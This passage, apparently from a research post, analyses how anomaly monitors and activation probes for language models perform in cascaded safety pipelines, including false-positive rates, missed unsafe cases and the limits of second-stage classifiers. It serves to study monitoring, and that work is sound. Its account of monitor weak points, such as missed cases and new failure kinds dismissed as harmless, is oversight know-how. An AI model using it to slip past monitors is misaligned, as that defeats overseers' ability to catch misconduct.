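The false-positive rates probably don't carry over to anomaly monitors. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless security questions, so the probes learned to ignore some of the ways legitimate requests resemble attacks. An anomaly monitor has no labelled attacks to learn this from, and a change of language alone can set it off, as in the earlier Swahili example. Padding had little effect on Google's selected probe, but that is no reason to expect an anomaly monitor to tolerate long inputs.

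An anomaly monitor may also be a weaker first stage in a cascade. If one of the best anomaly monitors in Chen and colleagues' comparison sent 5% of harmless cases to the second stage, it would fail to send roughly a quarter to a half of the unsafe cases. The operator could send more cases onward, but that would increase the second stage's workload.

Anthropic's second-stage text classifier can clear most of what the probe sends it because Anthropic trained it to recognise particular kinds of harm. But such a classifier might dismiss as harmless the new kinds of failure that anomaly monitors are meant to catch. A human reviewer or a general-purpose language model would be less restricted, but would cost more per case. Neither company's results measure how well such a reviewer would distinguish a new kind of misconduct from a new kind of legitimate work.
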